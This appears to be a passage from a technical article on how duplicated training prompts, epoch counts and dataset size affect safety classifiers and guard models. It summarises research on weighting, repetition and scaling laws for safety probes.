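| t | Boundary with 10 copies | Boundary with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.27 | −0.43 |
| 1,000 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.07 | −0.14 |

With 100 copies, training a thousand times longer (from 1,000 to 1,000,000) reduces the shift by only about 40%.

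Soudry and colleagues proved that this slowness is general. Over t training steps, the error in the boundary's direction shrinks roughly as 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t, so the training loss can be tiny long before the boundary settles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes late training as enlarging the weights while slowly rotating the boundary.

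The common rule of stopping when held-out loss starts to rise would end training well before the limit. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network whose held-out loss rose from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at epoch 4,000, even though its held-out error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The few remaining mistakes added more to the loss as the weights grew.

Copies can also change the speed of training. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that weighting the examples changes neither the final boundary nor the 1/ln t rate of convergence to it. But the paper's bound on the remaining error is smaller when the examples nearest that boundary have the most weight. Training may therefore speed up with ten copies of a borderline prompt and slow down with ten copies of an obvious one.

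### Why copies still matter in practice

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of importance weights fades in neural networks as the theory predicts. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but this effect had almost disappeared after 1,000 epochs. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random initialization.

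They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used for text classification, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs. With the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to training a safety classifier, although it weighted whole classes instead of single examples. It suggests that copies still act as weights when a developer stops after a few epochs, or after one, as Na did with LeanGuard.

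Regularisation can make the effect of extra copies permanent. An L2 penalty, which adds the squared length of the weight vector to the loss, stops the weights from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that the penalty preserved some of the effect of weighting, whereas dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, did not. In the one-feature example, the constant b approaches ½ ln k, which puts the boundary at −ln k/(2w). If a penalty holds w at 5, 100 copies leave the boundary at −0.46 however long training continues.

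In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing examples had a more lasting effect than reducing their weight. When they left out part of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss did not correct this. Removal changes which points the network trains on, so a deduplication program that also deletes distinct examples can do harm that extra weight on the remaining examples won't repair.

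The effect of extra copies also depends on the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the fading effect of weights to the exponential tail of cross-entropy. They proved that if the loss instead falls as a power of the score, the final boundary depends on the weights, so copies would keep their influence however long training runs.

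Most developers fine-tune language models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proved that Adam also approaches a maximum-margin boundary if each step uses the whole dataset. This boundary differs slightly from gradient descent's because the margin is measured relative to the weight vector's largest entry instead of its length. Adam can reach it in polynomial time, much faster than gradient descent approaches its own boundary. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, showed that a small constant in Adam's formula, included to prevent division by zero, brings Adam to the ordinary maximum-margin boundary much later in training. Neither boundary depends on how many copies of an example the dataset contains.

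Adam may behave differently with one example per step. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) found that the limit then depends on the dataset and on how training divides it into batches. Their formula sums the squared gradients of separate rows, so k copies count differently from one example with a weight of k. Copies could therefore move the boundary even in the limit, though this is an inference from the formula, not a result they report.

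Training for longer is also a poor remedy for duplicates, and deleting them is much easier than training until they stop affecting the classifier. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies noisy labels in data with more dimensions than examples. It proves that a classifier stopped at the right time gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the dataset grows. If training continues indefinitely, the probabilities become poorly calibrated and the expected loss on new data goes to infinity. The right stopping time in the proof depends on the unknown true weights, so it can't be calculated in practice.

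### Copies of a wrong label

A copied mistake affects the classifier more than a copied correct example, because the gradient is proportional to the classifier's error. Suppose a classifier gives attacks a probability of 0.95, and one attack is mislabelled "harmless". Its gradient is 0.95h, where h is the example's vector, while a correctly labelled attack at the same probability has a gradient of −0.05h. The mislabelled attack's gradient is 19 times as large and has the opposite sign, so ten copies of it would offset 190 correctly labelled attacks with similar vectors.

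If the same text also appears with the right label, no classifier can fit both rows. With one row labelled harmful and nine labelled harmless, the loss for that text is −ln p − 9 ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the text is harmful. This loss is lowest at p = 0.1. Xu and colleagues proved that example weights do determine the solution on the part of a dataset that a linear classifier can't separate, so longer training would not remove the copies' influence. The 165 training prompts in Aegis 2.0 that have both labels conflict in this way.

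If an example appears only with the wrong label, a large enough model can eventually fit that label. Extra copies make the model learn the mistake sooner, but in the limit of long training, one copy has the same effect as ten. That effect may still be large, because a mislabelled attack usually lies among correctly labelled ones and the boundary has to pass between them. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in one experiment. Weighting some examples more heavily still had little effect after long training, because the network could fit the wrong labels along with the right ones.

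Copying an example's label to its near-duplicates can spread a mistake. Suppose reviewers mislabel 10% of prompts, and their errors are independent. If nine reviewers each label one of nine versions of a request, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is less than 0.1%. If one reviewer labels the original and a program copies that label to the other eight, the chance that all nine are wrong is 10%. On average, 10% of labels are wrong either way, but when a copied label is wrong, there is no correctly labelled version to offset it. A developer with little time for checking labels could start with the prompts that have the most copies.

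### How much is a near-duplicate worth?

A near-duplicate adds more than an exact copy but usually less than an unrelated prompt. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, since ten people from one village tell them less about a country than ten people chosen at random. The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the "design effect" in 1965 to measure the loss. For n prompts in clusters of size m, where ρ is the correlation between two members of a cluster, the effective number of prompts is

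n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If a quantity has variance σ² and the n prompts are independent, their average has variance σ²/n. If the prompts come in clusters of m, each prompt also has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others in its cluster, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

A set of 10,000 prompts in clusters of ten amounts to about 1,220 effective examples if ρ = 0.8, and about 2,700 if ρ = 0.3. The table shows the same calculation for other cluster sizes, starting from 1,000 different requests.

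| Versions of each request | Total prompts | n_eff at ρ = 0.3 | n_eff at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2,703 | 1,220 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 3,257 | 1,247 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3,333 | 1,250 |

The effective number of examples cannot exceed the number of requests divided by ρ, however many versions of each request are added. With 1,000 requests and ρ = 0.8, going from ten versions of each to 100 adds only 27 effective examples, whereas adding another 1,000 requests with ten versions each would double the effective number.

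The formula is exact for averages, such as the average gradient at one point in training, but only a guide to how well a classifier will perform. In training, ρ is the correlation between the prompts' gradients, which change as training proceeds, so a developer can't use the cosine similarity of two embeddings instead. Rewordings may also show a classifier which words it can ignore, a benefit with no equivalent in a survey average. Minimal pairs are an extreme case, because their opposite labels make their gradients point in nearly opposite directions. The parts of the gradients due to shared words mostly cancel, leaving the parts due to the words that distinguish harmful from harmless. For such a pair, ρ would be negative, so the formula would count it as more than two prompts.

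Kish also gave a formula for unequal weights, n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw², which applies when some prompts have more exact copies than others. In the earlier example, one attack filled 901 rows and 99 others filled one row each. The formula gives an n_eff of 1.23, so those 1,000 rows estimate an average over attacks only slightly better than one example would.

Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, proposed a measure with a similar name for image classifiers. They assume that a class contains N distinct prototypes of equal size and that each new example matches one of them at random. If earlier examples cover E prototypes on average, the next one is new with probability 1 − E/N. After n examples, the expected number covered is

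E_n = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), where β = (N − 1)/N

With N = 1,000, the first 1,000 examples cover about 632 prototypes, and 10,000 cover almost all of them. Cui and colleagues point out that their measure differs from the effective sample size used in statistics, though both have a ceiling. Kish's formula measures how precisely the data estimate an average, while theirs measures how much of a class the data cover.

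Cui and colleagues balance classes by dividing each example's loss by E_n, the effective number of examples in its class. With 100 attacks, 900 harmless prompts and N = 1,000, each attack would get about 6.2 times the weight of a harmless prompt. Dividing by the actual number of examples would give it nine times the weight.

In practice N is unknown, so they tune β by experiment and use the same value for every class. Their formula takes only the number of rows as input and assumes the examples are a random sample. With N = 1,000, it gives 632 for the 1,000 attack rows above, which contain only 100 different attacks. A developer using it for a safety classifier should therefore remove exact copies before counting.

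## What have experiments on repeated training data found?

In some experiments on repetition, researchers train for more epochs; in others, they copy some examples or sample them more often than the rest. The results seem to conflict, mainly because researchers compare repetition with different alternatives.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 prompts for 50 epochs, so that it processes 25,000 examples, counting repeats. Comparing the result with five epochs on the same 500 prompts shows whether longer training helps. Comparing it with five epochs on 5,000 prompts, which is also 25,000 examples, shows whether new prompts would have helped more. Repeating prompts can work better than training for fewer epochs but worse than adding new prompts.

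### A guard model trained on 500 examples

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) ran an experiment of this kind on a safety classifier. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model, on examples from WildGuardMix. They trained it to write out its reasoning and then give a verdict on a prompt and the reply to it. To produce the reasoning for training, they gave each example and its correct labels to a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, which explained the labels. They filtered out or regenerated explanations that were repetitive or too long, or that openly referred to the labels.

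They trained on random subsets of several sizes for five epochs, and on one fixed set of 500 examples for 50 epochs. Each score below is an average over nine tests, five on prompts and four on replies.

| Distinct examples | Epochs | Passes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 74.6 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 78.0 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 12,500 | 82.8 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 | 84.0 |
| 500 | 50 | 25,000 | 82.8 |
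| Full set | 5 | Not stated | 84.1 |

The paper does not give the size of the full set after filtering. WildGuardMix has 86,759 training items, so 500 examples are probably around 1% of the filtered set or less.

With 50 epochs, the 500 examples came within 1.3 points of the full set (the paper's summary is "within 3%"). For the same number of passes, 5,000 different examples scored 1.2 points higher, and 2,500 different examples reached the same score with half the passes. New examples were therefore slightly better than repeats. When the team trained on four different subsets of 500 for five epochs, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so a luckier choice of 500 could have closed the gap.

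Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 77.4 on the same tests before fine-tuning, so training it on 500 examples for five epochs made it worse. That training lasted only about 78 steps at the team's batch size of 32, and the learning rate was low. Much of the improvement at 50 epochs may simply mean that five epochs were too few.

Earlier work on BERT found the same problem with short training. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) points out that the usual three epochs on 1,000 examples amount to only 96 steps. Training for 200 to 3,200 steps usually gave better and more consistent results. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020), researchers fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 random examples from each of three language tasks, using 25 random seeds. Many more runs failed than on the full datasets, but training for as many steps as on the full datasets made the results almost as consistent.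 A developer with only a few hundred labels should therefore choose a number of steps rather than copy the number of epochs from a project with far more data.

### Does the result depend on the written reasoning?

Sreedhar and colleagues did not train on 500 examples without reasoning, so their experiment can't show directly whether the reasoning matters, but there are reasons to think it does. The explanations averaged about 300 tokens, and every token adds to the loss, whereas a verdict alone is a few words long. A large model could probably memorise 500 verdicts within a few epochs, and the gradients would then be close to zero. Explanations take longer to memorise, and they also identify the part of an example that makes it harmful.

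Reasoning made little difference on the full set. A guard trained without it scored 83.2, compared with 84.1 for one trained with it, and cutting each explanation to one sentence of about 15 tokens also gave 84.1. Another guard, trained with reasoning on only half the examples, scored 84.7 when it gave its verdict directly, 1.5 points above the guard trained without explanations. Training on explanations therefore seems to help even when the guard doesn't write any in use, but none of these comparisons used only 500 examples. A developer who wants to train a probe or a small text classifier for 50 epochs can't assume the same result.

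The additional examples in the full training set mostly helped on test data from the same source. On WildGuardMix's own test prompts, F1 was 85.2 with 500 examples and 88.2 with the full set. The gap was wider on its test replies, where F1 was 71.6 and 78.5. On prompts from four other datasets, the averages were almost equal, at 83.5 and 83.7. However, those four datasets contain few jailbreaks, so these scores are weak evidence of how repetition affects the recognition of new attack phrasings.

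### New examples or more epochs in fine-tuning?

Two studies from 2026 compared repeating data with using new data for the same amount of fine-tuning and made opposite recommendations. Neither study trained safety classifiers.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned language models on tasks from four business customers. In runs with repeated passes over the data, doubling the dataset from 5,000 to 10,000 examples while keeping the number of passes the same lowered the loss on held-out data in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. In five of six cases, the lowest loss came from two passes over 15,000 examples, the largest dataset they tried.

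With 5,000 examples, held-out loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose. By eight epochs it was 40% to 120% above its minimum on the harder tasks. But an automated judge that scored the models' answers against each customer's requirements rated the eight-epoch models at least as highly as the two-epoch ones. As in Soudry and colleagues' image network, loss rose while the decisions stayed good. A developer who needs only a verdict from a classifier might stop training too early by following the loss. The rising loss matters more to a developer who uses the classifier's scores as probabilities, because it can mean that the classifier has become overconfident.

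In about half of the cases, the extra epochs also lowered scores on a separate test of following general instructions, which the judge did not measure. This decline matters much more for a guard that has to apply a policy the operator writes later than for a classifier with a fixed set of labels.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a large advantage for repetition when they trained models on long written solutions to problems and tested them on difficult mathematics and science questions. Every run in the comparison had 51,200 updates with one example each. Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answered 17% of the questions correctly after one epoch on 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples. The team had tuned the learning rate for the single-epoch run, so a badly chosen rate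 is unlikely to explain the difference.

The models trained for one epoch finished 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer can't be correct, so much of the gain probably came from learning to finish. The benefit stopped growing once a model could reproduce nearly all of its training text. Accuracy then fell for the smaller Qwen3-4B, from 29% at eight epochs to 12% at 128.

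Kopiczko and colleagues disagree with O'Neill and colleagues less than it seems, because both saw held-out loss rise with more epochs, but Kopiczko and colleagues judged their models by their final answers. A classifier that outputs only a label has no long answer to finish, so it would probably not get this benefit, though a guard that writes out its reasoning might. In Sreedhar and colleagues' experiment, some of the improvement between five and 50 epochs could have come from learning to reach a verdict in the required format.

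### Memorisation and unfamiliar prompts

A test set from the same source as the training data can hide the harm from too many epochs. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B after three and ten epochs of the same kind of fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Both used the same dataset, so the longer run had more updates as well as more repetition.

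Accuracy on GSM8K, a test close to the training data, was 75.6% after three epochs and 76.4% after ten. Average accuracy on six less similar tests fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. The harm was not consistent across these six, since about half of the fall came from a single test and the ten-epoch model did better on another.

Ruan and colleagues also added a short, neutral opening to each GSM8K prompt, such as a remark about working through the problem together. With these additions, the three-epoch model averaged 74.1% accuracy and the ten-epoch model, which had scored higher on the original prompts, averaged 72.4%. Jailbreak wrappers also add text around a request, though they are much longer and attackers write them to mislead. If classifiers behave similarly, a developer who uses familiar test prompts to choose the number of epochs could choose too many. However, the study did not test classifiers,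 and the difference it found was only about two percentage points.

### How many epochs are useful in pretraining?

Repetition became an important subject in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict general text, because developers expected to run out of new text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) published the standard early result in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters, holding the total amount of training fixed and varying how much of the text was new. A model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

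They summarised the declining value of repeats in a formula for the effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four epochs are then worth about as much as training on 3.7U tokens of new text, and 16 epochs are worth about 10.5U. However long training continues, the repeated dataset is never worth more than about 16U tokens of new text.

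Too many epochs can make a model worse, which the formula cannot represent. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with a single epoch on the same data and with the same amount of training on new data. Repetition left the model worse than a single epoch in about a quarter of the runs where they could make that comparison. A second epoch, however, was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text.

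They also explained why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. With the dataset fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more unique text, the best number stayed near four on ordinary web text.

We can't use these numbers to choose how many epochs to train a safety classifier. A set of 5,000 prompts with 100 tokens each has only half a million tokens, while a typical guard model has 8 billion parameters. A classifier also starts from a pretrained language model and is trained to produce a label instead of predicting every word.

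One finding about order may be more useful because it is easy to apply. When Chai and Xiong showed a model each part of the dataset several times in a row, held-out loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte (a measure of how well the model predicts text, where lower is better). Reordering the parts within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01. This is a reason for developers who copy examples on purpose to shuffle the file, so that the copies don't sit next to each other.

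### Copying images and malware

Most evidence on uneven repetition in classifiers comes from images and malware. Aghabagherloo and colleagues followed their two-feature simulation with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They copied images at random, so some appeared more often than others, but they didn't favour any class.

| Copies added | Standard network, test accuracy | Adversarially trained network, test accuracy |
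|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 41.2% |
| 30% | 74.1% | 27.4% |
| 60% | 75.1% | 20.9% |

Adversarial training means training on images with small changes calculated to fool the network. Copies seemed to help the standard network. But they also add training steps to each epoch, and 70.7% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10, on which good networks exceed 95%. The extra steps might account for the whole gain.

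The harm to the adversarially trained network is harder to explain. At 30%, most of the copied images would have counted only twice, which seems too small a change to cause a 14-point drop, and the copies did not make the network more resistant to attack. The paper does not report how much results varied between repeated runs, so this result needs replication before developers of guards rely on it. Only the simulation provides evidence that favouring one class does harm, because the CIFAR-10 experiment did not test this.

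Malware detection is closer to jailbreak detection, since attackers reuse and modify working code much as they reuse wrappers. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) studied classifiers that turn a program's code into an image and identify its malware family. The researchers kept the test set fixed and removed every near-duplicate of a test image from the training pool. They then trained classifiers either on one image from each group of near-duplicates or on randomly drawn images. Accuracy depended on the number of distinct groups in the training set. Adding duplicates did not raise it to the level the classifiers had seemed to reach when the training data contained copies of the test images.

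An earlier study of malicious Android apps, *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022), found signs that large groups of duplicates lead detectors to neglect small groups. In a jailbreak dataset, popular wrappers would form the large groups and rare attacks would form the small ones.

### Testing duplicates with the size held fixed

Deleting duplicates usually shrinks a dataset, which makes it hard to tell whether a change in performance comes from less repetition or from less data. *Primus* (2025), a project that collected cybersecurity text for training language models, avoided this problem. Its developers removed the duplicates from 1.21 billion tokens of web text, which left 0.23 billion, and then drew a random sample of the same size from the original text. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model for two epochs on each set.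 The model trained on deduplicated text did significantly better on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

Both sets had the same number of tokens, so the duplicates had taken up space that different text could have filled. A developer could use the same design by training one classifier on 10,000 deduplicated prompts and another on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from the original data, then testing both on attacks from another source.

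Sreedhar and colleagues tested repeating difficult examples more often than others when training a guard model. They had a trained guard classify each WildGuardMix training example four times, and it was right all four times on 85% of them. They treated the examples it classified correctly two or three times as difficult, added extra copies of them to the training set and trained the guard for a second round. Average F1 rose from 84.1 to 84.8. The repetition may not have caused the gain, because the second round also gave the guard more training on all the other examples, and the paper has no second round without the extra copies for comparison.

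### Repeating a small subset many times

The two most striking results on uneven repetition point in opposite directions. Both come from models that researchers trained from scratch.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, found that repeating a small fraction of the training data can make a language model much worse. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, usually with 90% new text and 10% from a small repeated subset. When the subset was 0.1% of the total and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size.

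The damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of repeats. Because the repeated share stayed at 10%, more repeats meant a smaller subset. The subset was too large to memorise with few repeats, and with very many it was so small that memorising it took little of the model's capacity. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that between these extremes, the model could memorise the subset but used much of its capacity to do so. The worst results came at about the point where loss on the repeated text approached zero, which supports this explanation. A developer can look for the same warning sign by measuring training loss separately on the most heavily copied prompts.

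Concentrating repeats in less text does much less damage when each text appears only a few times. Chai and Xiong compared two training sets with the same number of extra copies. In the first, half of the training tokens came from text that appeared twice. In the second, a third came from text that appeared four times, and the loss was only 0.004 bits per byte higher.

*Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) found that repetition greatly improved learning on arithmetic tasks. In one task, a small network had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million. Its score was the number of divisors from 1 to 100 that it predicted correctly.

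The first experiments repeated every example equally often. After processing about 1 billion examples, counting repeats, networks trained only on new examples scored 27, while networks trained on 25 million examples about 42 times each scored 62. But too much repetition hurt performance, as networks trained on only 1 million examples stopped improving at 21.

They then repeated only a small, random subset, drawing a quarter of the training examples from a fixed set of 50,000 while the rest were new. Over 600 million training examples, counting repeats, each example in the fixed set appeared about 3,000 times. These networks scored 67 on average, compared with 25 for networks that saw only new examples. Another task was to multiply two numbers and find the remainder after division by 67. None of the networks trained only on new examples learned this task, but 58% of those trained with a repeated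 subset reached 99% accuracy.

Selecting the repeated examples for particular properties gave little or no improvement over choosing them at random. However, the networks failed to learn if each batch contained only repeated examples or only the others. Charton and Kempe cannot explain why repetition helps so much.

### Why the results differ

Hernandez and colleagues held the total amount of training fixed, as did Charton and Kempe, so the amount of training alone can't explain their opposite results. The studies differed in how much the models learned from new examples. In the language models, new text steadily improved predictions, so every repeated passage replaced something useful. In the arithmetic tasks, networks that saw only new examples learned slowly or not at all, so replacing some of those examples with repeats did little harm, and repetition somehow got learning started.

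A guard model can usually recognise some harmful requests before fine-tuning, as the score of 77.4 shows, so it doesn't need repetition to start learning. It is also unlikely to run out of capacity by memorising a few thousand prompts, although a small probe might. Neither result is therefore a good guide to how much one extra copy of a jailbreak will help or harm a guard model.

The more relevant experiments mostly agree once you account for what each one compares. When the examples are fixed and training has been too short, more epochs help. When the number of passes is fixed, new examples usually do better than repeats, except for models that need practice completing long answers. When the size of the dataset is fixed, removing duplicates makes room for more variety. The table gives the comparison behind each main result.

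| Study and task | Kind of repetition | What stayed fixed | Result | How far it carries over to prompt classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sreedhar and colleagues: guard model with written reasoning | Equal: 500 examples for 50 epochs | Passes, against 5,000 examples for five epochs | F1 lower by 1.2 points | Directly to guards that write reasoning; unknown for others |
| *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*: sentence classification | Equal: 1,000 examples for more epochs | Training steps, against the full dataset | Almost as consistent as with full data | Well, for fine-tuned text classifiers |
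| O'Neill and colleagues: business tasks | Equal: 5,000 examples repeated | Passes, against 10,000 examples | Higher held-out loss | Partly; higher loss may not mean worse verdicts |
| Kopiczko and colleagues: long solutions to problems | Equal: up to 128 epochs | Updates | Much higher accuracy, partly from finishing answers | Poorly, except perhaps to guards that write reasoning |
| Ruan and colleagues: mathematics | Equal: ten epochs against three | Dataset | Similar on familiar tests, about two points lower on others | Plausible warning, untested in classifiers |
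| Muennighoff and colleagues: pretraining | Equal: up to four epochs | Total tokens | Nearly as good as new text | Poorly; the numbers don't transfer |
| Aghabagherloo and colleagues: photographs | Uneven: random images copied | Distinct images | Accuracy rose in a standard network and halved in an adversarially trained one | Poorly; needs replication |
| *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*: malware families | Uneven: near-duplicates in training | Test set | Accuracy depended on distinct groups | Fairly well, since attackers also reuse material |
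| *Primus*: cybersecurity text | Uneven: duplicates kept or removed | Tokens in the dataset | Better without duplicates | The design carries over better than the result |
| Hernandez and colleagues: pretraining | Uneven: small subset repeated | Total tokens and repeated share | Worse, especially at intermediate repeats | Poorly, except as a warning about small models |
| Charton and Kempe: arithmetic | Uneven: small random subset repeated | Total passes | Much better than new examples alone | Poorly; guards don't start from scratch |

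## How many labelled prompts does a safety classifier need?

A learning curve shows how a classifier's error falls as its training set grows. Labelling a redundant example is wasteful where the curve is steep, because a new example could have lowered the error, but it matters little where the curve is flat, because new examples would hardly help either.

The most detailed learning curves for safety classifiers come from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026). Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 language models, using between 32 and 1 million labels for each. They measured error as E = 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect.

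### Why public datasets hide the curve

Wu and Wei first tried 26 public safety datasets. On 14 of them, they could also test a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. Its AUROC on these was between 0.70 and 1.00, so many of the labels could be predicted from wording alone. If most harmful prompts in a dataset contain words such as "steal" and few harmless ones do, a probe can learn the difference from a few examples. With only 32 labels, probes on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B reached a median AUROC of 0.90.

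Datasets like these can't show how much duplicates hurt performance. If 32 prompts are nearly enough, deleting half of 10,000 will hardly change the score, even if the deleted prompts would have helped against harder attacks. The datasets were also too small to show the whole curve, since none gave Wu and Wei more than about 32,000 labels to train on.

### Six datasets of minimal pairs

They therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, each with up to a million labels.

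| Dataset | What the probe has to judge | What differs within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whether a statement is false | The answer, such as the military branch a person served in |
| Sycophancy | Whether an assistant is agreeing with a false claim | The user's claim |
| Policy violation | Whether some content breaks a given policy clause | The clause |
| General harm | Whether a request is harmful | A few words of the request, usually about seven |
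| Jailbreak | Whether a request inside a wrapper is harmful | The request |
| Prompt injection | Whether a request hidden in an email, web page or other data is harmful | The request |

For the general harm dataset, Anthropic's model Claude rewrote requests from 31 public collections as a real person might type them. It also wrote a harmless version of each. For example, it paired a question about which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes with the same question about stage money.

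While Claude was writing, a program counted the words that appeared in only one half of a pair. If a word had appeared only in the harmful request in at least 30 more pairs than it had appeared only in the harmless one, the program listed it for use in later harmless requests, and vice versa. This reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. Even after another round of editing, "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 7,377 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one, out of about 523,000. A separate check flagged the labels of about 5% of pairs as doubtful, but Wu and Wei kept those pairs.

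Wu and Wei tested two kinds of probe. The last-token probe reads one layer of the language model at the end of the prompt. The all-layer probe, which follows the design of Cunningham and colleagues, reads every layer at every token and outputs the highest score after smoothing. They trained each probe three times at each of ten dataset sizes and tested it on 36,000 other examples.

### The two laws

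The first law describes the error that remains when labels are plentiful. With a million labels from the truth dataset, the all-layer probe's error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 on the largest (72 billion). The results for the seven sizes lie close to a power law:

E(N) = A N^(−α)

Here N is the size of the monitored model in billions of parameters, A is the error at 1 billion, and α determines how quickly the error falls with size. The fitted values are A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, so doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. Wu and Wei call E(N) the floor, because the classifier's error approaches it as the number of labels grows.

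The second law describes how a probe's error falls toward its floor, E(N), as labels are added. With very few labels, the error starts near chance, at 0.5, so it can fall by 0.5 − E(N). Wu and Wei tried six formulas for the fraction of this drop that remains after D labels, and chose D₀/(D + D₀). This fraction is one half when D equals D₀, so D₀ is the number of labels a probe needs to get halfway from chance to its floor. It was about 8,200 for the smallest model and 240 for the largest.

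Since D₀ fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, they replaced the seven separate values with B/√N, where B is 3,400 for all sizes. This gives

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The number of labels, D, appears only in the product D√N, where N is the model size. A model four times as large therefore needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance to its floor, which is also lower.

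### What redundancy might cost

For a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the error floor is 0.15 × 7.6^(−0.22), or 0.096, which is 0.404 below chance. With 10,000 labels, D√N is about 27,600, so the fraction of that gap remaining is 3,400/(3,400 + 27,600), or 0.11. The error is then 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.11, or 0.140. The same calculation gives 0.176 with 5,000 labels and 0.119 with 20,000.

If half of the 10,000 labels were redundant, the probe's error would be 0.176 instead of 0.140. This example illustrates the formula, but Wu and Wei did not test it. The table repeats the calculation for other dataset sizes.

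| Labels collected | Error if all add something new | Error if half add nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 0.140 | 0.176 | 0.036 |
| 100,000 | 0.101 | 0.106 | 0.005 |

The difference peaks at 0.069, with about 1,700 labels. Redundancy therefore matters most to a developer with a few thousand labels, and one with 100,000 could ignore much of it.

For real near-duplicates, the effective number of examples (from the section on extra copies) would be a better value for D than the number of distinct requests. The illustration also assumes that redundancy doesn't change the error floor, and the formula has no term for such a change. If duplicates took up so much of the dataset that it had no examples of a whole type of attack, collecting more of the same data might never bring the error down to the floor for a varied dataset.

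### How well the formulas fit

On the truth dataset, the second formula had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.030 across 70 measurements on Qwen2.5, and its largest error was 0.115. The figure of 0.036 in the illustration is barely larger than the typical error, so it is only a rough estimate.

The probe on Qwen2.5-7B, the 7.6-billion-parameter model in the example, needed about 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15, about twice the 8,000 that the formula predicts. Using this model's own halfway point of 2,100 labels in the calculation raises the penalty for having 5,000 redundant labels out of 10,000 from 0.036 to about 0.05.

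The law for model size fits policy violations less well than the other tasks, with an average error of 0.016 compared with 0.005 to 0.010. Wu and Wei suspect noisy labels, because the policy violation dataset combines human votes, categories listed by the original sources and the judgments of language models.

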